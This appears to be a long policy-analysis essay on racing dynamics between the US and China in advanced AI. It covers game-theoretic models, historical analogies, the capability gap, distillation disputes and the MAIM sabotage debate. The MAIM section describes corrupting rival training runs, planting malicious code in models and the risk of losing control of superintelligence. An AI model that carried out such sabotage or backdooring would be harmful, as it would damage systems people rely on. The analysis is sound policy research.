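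When the danger is in a middle range, restraint depends on how soon each firm sees what the other has built. Suppose safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, and a firm can hide a new model for six months. By racing in secret, it can gain a lead worth three months of work at top speed before its rival reacts. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting, and beyond a certain length neither firm can trust the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

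This result is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues because it concerns a different kind of knowledge. Learning how strong a rival is may make competitors rush, while a promise to go slowly is worth keeping if they can quickly learn that a rival has sped up. An inspector would probably reveal both, so the net effect of inspection depends on how decisive the race is and whether the rivals were already holding back.

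A modest improvement in monitoring a rival could be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good, but each fears that the other is a type that never stops. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 per cent. With the model's time unit taken as a year, both firms may stop immediately if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to see the other stop first, and neither ever stops. If it takes less than seven months, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

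### Buying restraint with knowledge

A leader may also be able to keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that make ordinary, profitable AI discoveries on the way to a "transformative" one, which benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. In the deal the paper examines, the laggard gives up research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing.

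When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out without a deal. When ordinary discoveries are worth more and the stakes of the final discovery are high, *The IAEA Solution* concludes that the leader and laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both accept the deal. At three or more, the leader refuses, because the laggard is too little of a threat to justify the deal.

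Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If losing the race is a quarter as harmful as in that example, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader never offers one because it has less to fear from a race.

Money would often fail where knowledge works. A leader that pays cash keeps pulling ahead until the laggard can no longer compete, and then it has no reason to go on paying. The laggard foresees this and races from the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. (For some values of the model only cash works.)

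The deal can also hold when the rivals don't know everything about each other's progress. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer not to when the final discovery is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. But a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though nobody cheated.

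Stafford and Trager regard the NPT as a bargain of this kind. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Governments without the bomb objected that they were getting nothing in return, and the text approved by the UN General Assembly in June 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build weapons within a decade, which puts them at roughly the middle distance in the model. But one historian of the treaty argues that the United States was not committed to providing civilian nuclear assistance when it ratified, and some studies find that countries that received such assistance were more likely to seek weapons.

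The treaty also had several leaders and many laggards, while the model has one of each. In the example above, a leader with one laggard two discoveries behind and another three behind would want a deal with the closer one only. The closer laggard might then refuse to stop racing while the other continued, or might pass on what it had received. This is only an inference from the two-player result, and a leader might make a deal with both laggards if it would otherwise have to race both.

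### Germany, the missile gap and Sputnik

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Further calculations showed this was very unlikely, but he and some colleagues were still worried when they tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this willingness to take risks partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

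They also think the race became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, so the United States had a much better idea of what more effort would achieve. By 1944 it was spending 0.4 per cent of its national income on the project. The model predicts less caution at this stage.

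The timing of the test fits the model less well. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test took place in July. In the model, a state whose only rival has dropped out chooses full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. Fear of Germany may explain why the project started and grew, but the project continued for some other reason. The early publications are also doubtful evidence of caution, since keeping a dangerous discovery secret can be a precaution too.

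The missile gap is an example of private information. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would consider itself beaten and give in to Soviet demands. But he did not prove the claim, and the Americans, believing they were behind, hurried to build their own missiles. When they discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

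In the model, a state that knows it is far behind competes less, and one that knows only that it is weak gambles. The US Air Force seems to have been closer to the first position, because it had an estimate of its rival's strength as well as its own. It wrongly estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, yet the United States still raced. The United States also kept building after 1961, when it knew it was ahead, and had over a thousand missiles by 1965. The case also differs from the model because the danger came mainly from the number of weapons, while the model is about accidents with a new technology.

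The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the case where information is public and the gap is small. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and treated the American satellite programme with little urgency, but he made it a priority after the launch. An American attempt failed in December 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. Public proof of a close rival sped the Americans up. The case differs from the model because Sputnik ended the race to launch the first satellite and started a new one, whereas the model's race ends when somebody wins. It also differs because a failed satellite launch did not endanger other countries.

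Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik happened in the same month and involved the same two rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify one as a large gap with private information and the other as a small gap with public information, which they can do only in hindsight. The cases show that beliefs about a rival's progress changed how fast states worked, but they are much weaker evidence on whether public or private information leads to more accidents.

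### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. A state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against a safe victory worth 1, and can exceed 1. This is the main difference from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival.

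Roussel and colleagues measure technological uncertainty with a number that acts as the inverse of decisiveness, and they plot cases equivalent to a decisiveness of 5 and of 10. If the two states are equally advanced and the loser gets nothing, then at a decisiveness of 5 both race when *C* is below 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.2, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does. At a decisiveness of 10, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. When the states are unequal, a fourth outcome is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

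The paper models only two players because computing power and talent are concentrated, and leaves more players for future work. Drawing on Armstrong and colleagues, the authors expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium. A simple extension of their formulas, not included in the paper, supports this. With three equal states and a decisiveness of 5, the lower threshold rises from 0.76 to 1.35 and the upper from 2.2 to 3.2. They rise because a state that breaks the pause now beats two paused rivals, and a state that pauses alone faces two that are racing.

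They also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier, again citing Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt this. In the case they plot, with a decisiveness of 5, a race is safer when both states know the gap between them than when each knows only its own strength. The two models differ in other ways, so this result does not refute the conjecture, but the conjecture could easily be wrong.

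### A racer the others cannot see

A few models, including Armstrong and colleagues', allow three or more racers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a shared disaster cancels out of each player's comparisons however many players there are. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that see each other perfectly never go beyond a certain level of technology, and they say the argument extends to any number of firms. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race game to larger groups, with language models as the players. These models assume the number of racers is known.

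The following argument therefore relies on an invented example. In a race without luck, where enmity is 0.9, A is 0.9 ahead of B and knows of no other rival, so it chooses full safety. But C is working in secret, only 0.3 behind A, and can see what A does. C cuts its safety to just under 0.7 and wins, with a 30 per cent risk of disaster. A's expected payoff is 0.07. If A had known about C, it would have cut its own safety to 0.33 and won, with a 67 per cent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.33. C's secrecy therefore makes A lose the race but also makes a disaster less likely.

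If A suspects that C exists but isn't sure, any safety level between 0.33 and 1 would be a mistake, because A would give up some safety and still lose to C if C exists. If *q* is the probability that C exists, full safety is worth 1 − 0.93*q* to A, and cutting safety to 0.33 is worth 0.33. A keeps full safety until *q* reaches about 72 per cent. Above that, it cuts safety to 0.33, even if C turns out not to exist.

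Whether finding out for certain would make A safer depends on how suspicious A already is. If A's suspicion is 50 per cent, A takes every precaution and the overall risk of disaster is 15 per cent. Finding out would raise the average risk to 33 per cent, because half the time A would discover C and cut corners. If A's suspicion is 80 per cent, A already cuts corners and the risk is 67 per cent. Finding out would lower the average to 53 per cent. If luck played a larger part in the race, both A and C would have less reason to take risks.

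B, rather than A, may discover C. B cannot win, so it cares only about who does and whether there is a disaster. If it is equally hostile to both, it expects a payoff of 0.07 if it keeps quiet and 0.03 if it warns A, because the warning would make A reckless. B should warn A only if it values A's victory more than about twice as much as C's. A therefore learns little about C from B's silence.

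## What each side can see of the others' AI programmes

In the last example, C worked in complete secrecy. A real programme to build advanced AI would be hard to hide because it needs chips, electricity and researchers. Its rivals may still misjudge how far it has got and what it is for, and in AI it is not obvious who C is.

### Candidates for the third rival

Russia could use its nuclear arsenal to protect China or exploit a crisis, but it is unlikely to win the AI race itself. Published comparisons of the leading models set American ones against Chinese ones and seldom mention a Russian one.

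The middle powers are unlikely to win the race, and Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI begins to speed up AI research. But they are well placed to watch the leaders. Chinese companies use American chips in South-east Asian data centres, and Britain tests both countries' models. Acting together, the middle powers could learn much that the American and Chinese governments would each like to know.

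The companies know the technology best and pay for most of its development. Segal puts American private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also have aims of their own. Around the start of 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even as American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

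So Russia is the best candidate if the question is who might join or exploit a fight, and the companies are the best candidate if the question is who knows what.

### Chips, power, people and papers

Advanced chips are scarce and hard to do without, so they are a useful sign of how much a country can attempt. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Segal's figures for large clusters in May 2025 imply a ratio of only five to one. The estimates may differ because of their dates or what they count. The higher the true ratio, the more efficient Chinese engineers must be, or the more help they must be getting from American models, to stay as close as they are.

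Counting chips by country is also becoming less reliable. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, is planning a 300-megawatt data centre in Brazil. A data centre that large is easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

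Electricity is a poorer guide. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and some Americans expect this to decide the race. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's power and that no amount of power replaces missing chips. Hiring can mislead too. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

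Outsiders learn about training methods and military uses mostly from what researchers publish. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of American models. In one paper, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The paper came out in 2025 and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so this is evidence of what the unit did some time ago. Papers like this also cover only work that the military let its researchers publish.

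### How far behind Chinese models are

A released model is better evidence because rivals can test it. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of their best models, so anyone can download and run the models. The best American models are closed, so a Chinese tester can only send them questions.

Tests often contradict developers' claims. DeepSeek said its V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best American models (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap for the same model, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Other estimates come from the research group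 Epoch AI, from Bloomberg Intelligence, and from Stanford's annual AI Index, which Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) summarises.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | Scores of the top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
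| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | Performance of American and Chinese models | As little as 3% |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Scores on an index of many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

A percentage gap between models' scores means little without the rate of progress. Suppose the best American model scores 150 and the best Chinese one 145.5, a gap of 3 per cent. China is 3.6 months behind if the American score is rising by 15 points a year, but almost 11 months behind if it is rising by 5. Percentages from different scales are also not comparable. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3 per cent as the lowest on record, although Stanford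 had already reported 2.7 per cent in April.

Measuring the gap in months is also difficult because companies release models at intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model released in October scores 146. The Chinese model is nine months behind if we count from the January model, which it has passed, or three months behind if we count from the July model, which it has not matched. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores to estimate when American models reached 146 gives a gap of 5.4 months. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the disagreement between the American and British institutes.

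All these estimates leave out models that nobody has released. Let *g* be the gap in months between releases, *u* the time an American company keeps a new level of performance to itself before releasing it, and *c* the same delay for a Chinese company. Then

actual gap = *g* + *u* − *c*

If *g* is 7, *u* is 4 and *c* is 1, the actual gap is 10 months. If *g* is still 7 but *u* is 1 and *c* is 5, the gap is 3 months. The known Chinese companies probably have the shorter delays, since most of them publish their best models and need the attention, and that would make the actual gap wider than the public one. But a secret military programme, or a group that had stolen an American model, would have good reason to release nothing.

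Each side also knows its own delay better than the other's. Suppose *u* is 4 and *c* is 1, and each government knows its own companies' delay but knows only that the other's is between 0 and 6 months. Washington then estimates the gap at 5 to 11 months, and Beijing estimates it at 6 to 12. Washington can be even this precise only if American companies tell it what they have.

A more exact estimate of the lead might not change policy much. In some models, a leader with a close rival takes more risks, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who wanted to slow down could cite the same figure to argue that there is time to do so.

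### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from an American think tank, concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. This casts doubt on a common assumption in the case for racing, that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence too. Chinese policy documents emphasise practical use. In January 2026 eight government agencies published plans for AI in manufacturing that included support for adapting models to industrial work, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

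Much of this evidence fits either view about equally well. China would copy what it could from American models, publish weights and build small, efficient systems if it mainly wanted cheap AI in its factories, but it might do the same for now if it wanted superintelligence and was short of chips. How China uses its best chips would be more informative, though outsiders cannot easily see this. A government set on superintelligence would probably reserve them for a few very large training runs, even if that left fewer for paying customers. Tencent said in November that its model training would slow down, which could mean that the state is not favouring it, that chips are scarce for everyone, or that the state has given them to someone else.

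The companies may also be more ambitious than the state. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model that immediately ranked first on a widely watched coding leaderboard. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* quotes an expert who saw the release as a risky attempt to escape the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative.

Beijing has a similar problem reading American intentions. The think tank CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A cautious Chinese reader might treat these proposals as a sign of what officials are considering, even though CNAS does not make policy. CNAS also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and unnoticed, so the two governments could disagree about whether either already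 had it.

### The accusation over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. NDTV reports that the researchers warned against relying too much on the method, because it leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Developers everywhere use distillation, and the dispute is about collecting answers in bulk against the provider's terms.

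On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the allegations that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies described false accounts and a grey market of intermediaries, with traffic rerouted automatically when a provider blocked it. In February, as Just Security also reports, Anthropic had accused three of the same companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

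The agencies were more careful about Beijing's part, saying that the companies had probably acted with the government's awareness but stopping short of saying it had directed them. NDTV, citing one source, reports that Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies acting on government orders would have had less need to ask, but the government could still have known what was happening and let it continue.

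China's Commerce Ministry called US accusations of malicious AI distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It said distillation was common, including among American firms, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called for cooperation (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told the Americans they were open to acting if the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

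Estimates of China's strength depend more on how much of its progress distillation explains than on whether distillation breaks a contract. An American official familiar with those talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, and Moonshot denies having used it to build Kimi K3. If Washington is right, China depends on access to American models and will struggle to overtake them, since it cannot distil models that have not been released. If the others are right, blocking access will slow China much less.

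The next year may not settle this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to nine months. But the new chip restrictions and the action against distillation came within a few months of each other, so a wider gap would not show which had worked.

The Chinese companies could also learn from the accusation which of their methods the Americans had detected, much as Brezhnev's warning about South Africa revealed something about Soviet satellites. The agencies even publicly suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. A Chinese developer now has reason to distrust what it collects, and can respond by putting the same question to several American models. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers.

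### Open weights, theft and sharing

When Chinese companies publish their models' weights, everyone else can examine them. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights within weeks of releasing the model, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* compares the company's claims about it with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. Russia can download the same weights without any agreement with Beijing. But the weights do not include the training data or a full account of the method. If China were sharing those with Russia, outsiders would find it much harder to detect, so the lack of public evidence is little reason to think it isn't happening.

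Theft could reveal more than distillation does, because a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself, perhaps before its release. The victim might also not notice a careful theft, whereas distillation leaves millions of requests in a company's records. Google's threat researchers reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

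American companies also share some information with each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models and published the results (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). The September advisory urged AI companies and cloud providers to pool intelligence on distillation (ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*). A distiller who spreads requests over several companies may look harmless to each of them, so pooling weak signals should help, as it did in the example of two watchers.

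### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, working independently with unreleased models, each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. On 2 December the NSA referred to the discoveries and called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that should also resist quantum computers. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirmed that it had received a briefing, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The Americans had also briefed Britain's cyber agency, which considered the discovery new and valid, The Record reported in December 2026 in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

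OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on 5 December about encryption weaknesses they had found using unreleased AI. They named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods or when they made the discoveries. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

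A rival could still learn a good deal. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new American post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption. Each assurance helped the public judge the danger but also narrowed an attacker's search. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) describes a Financial Times report that narrowed it further.

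The most useful clue may be that two companies succeeded independently. Suppose a Chinese laboratory with similar models had thought such weaknesses were probably hard to find. It saw a 90 per cent chance that a capable laboratory would succeed one time in ten, and a 10 per cent chance that it would succeed seven times in ten. It would then have put its own chance of success at 16 per cent. Learning of two independent successes would raise that to about 61 per cent. If a search costs a quarter of what success is worth, it becomes worthwhile only after the announcement. The rise would be smaller if the two companies searched in similar ways, or if others searched, failed and said nothing.

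China may already have found the same weaknesses. If so, it learned from the announcement that others knew about them, and that it would have less opportunity to exploit them as organisations changed their encryption. Washington can learn very little from China's silence, because China would have reason to keep quiet whether or not it had found the weaknesses.

The statement also showed that American companies had unreleased models capable of this work, so *u* in the earlier formula is greater than zero. Withholding the dates made it harder for a rival to estimate its size.

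The companies acted somewhat independently of the American government. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that they were continuing. Washington had learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to tell it, and even then it may not have been able to decide what they would look for next.

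### A misread cargo

AI can also distort what one side believes about the other. In spring 2026, during the war in Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials checked the report and stopped the operation. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest account.

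*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further than the evidence. It draws on a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, one of whom said a report had almost started a war. Nobody boarded the ship, and CNN could not establish what it was carrying. The case is also not evidence of how well either country understands the other's AI programme.

The episode shows how a weak guess about a rival can come to look like established intelligence. The officers who received the report could not tell from its format that its central claim came from a chatbot. If they had boarded the ship, Beijing would have had to judge whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or invented a pretext, and Washington would have struggled to prove that a chatbot was to blame.

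## Sabotage and preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

A state that fears a rival's AI programme could try to break the programme before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, and they think this expectation may deter every state from trying. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns only the United States and China.

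### The MAIM proposal

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states have a motive to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival could control the system. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and they could not rely on its promise to leave them alone. If it lost control of the system, they would also be in danger.

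A rival also needs to know when to act. The main warning sign in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems build their own successors by doing AI research without human help. Hendrycks expects this to involve thousands of AI systems working for months, which would give a rival time to notice and intervene. The rival could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to give the other side a chance to back down. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

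Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Suppose success is worth 50 to A and a sabotaged attempt is worth −20. The threat then keeps A out of the race if sabotage would stop it more than 71 per cent of the time. If A expects success to bring world domination and values it at 500, the threshold rises to 96 per cent.

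*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. The precedents it cites are Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The sabotage was not mutual in any of these cases, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

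### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a state would see enough of a rival's AI project to act on. The rival might spread training over many sites or put it underground, and even an open project might not reveal how dangerous its AI was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that most laboratories' security is too weak to keep out a well-resourced state. Both points may be true today, but a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres better and tighten security.

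A rival that can see the project still has to decide when the project has gone too far. The United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

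Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that vague limits can deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. The automation of AI research is gradual, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had happened.

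Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Physical attacks have a similar problem. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If sabotage only delays a project, it falls well short of the 96 per cent in the example above.

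Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that China could use a cheaper method, planting malicious code in an American model or merely claiming to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work.

Sabotage could also lead to war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

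According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that rivals would have reason to attack even without a written doctrine, and that agreed limits, inspections and a known ladder of escalation would make such attacks less likely. This is a fair reply, but those measures need the most cooperation from governments that trust each other least. Without them, MAIM would mostly make sabotage seem legitimate to states.

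*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why nuclear deterrence does not carry over to a race for AGI. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is larger than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*

where *I* is the cost of the strike, *π* its chance of disarming the enemy, and *D* the damage if it fails. With a cost of 1 and an even chance of success, the prize must exceed 102 if failure would cost 100, and 1,002 if it would cost 1,000. In the model's AGI race, where the loss from a shared disaster cancels out, a larger disaster deters nobody. Sabotage could restore some deterrence, since a state could avoid it by not racing.

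### Which beliefs lead to an attack

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and gives his personal judgement of the odds for each. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage or attack to delay American development by at least six months. If it causes such a delay, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe. If they doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence, as many influential people in China do, they may see no reason to attack.

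In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask whether a state would fight to deny it to a rival or to keep it for itself. They consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Most of the debate on MAIM, by contrast, is about prevention.

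The earlier model of attack on suspicion suggests a reason. Suppose a state without AGI would lose 50 in a war with a nuclear-armed rival and 60 if the rival's programme made it dominant. It should attack only if it puts the chance of that at above 83 per cent, and it has to guess what AGI can do. A state that already has AGI knows more about this, and its new weapons may have cut the cost of war to 20. Even if losing the monopoly would cost it only 40, it attacks when it thinks a rival is more likely than not to catch up. (The numbers are invented, and Burdette and Demelash's own reasons may differ.)

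### RAND's two-country games

RAND, an American research organisation, has published several models of this contest. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a race between two identical countries, one of which is certain to build AGI. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents accidents, misuse or war.

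A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival whenever

(½ − *x*) × (payoff for being first − payoff for being second) > shared cost

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 16, and each country's payoffs are:

| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
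| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

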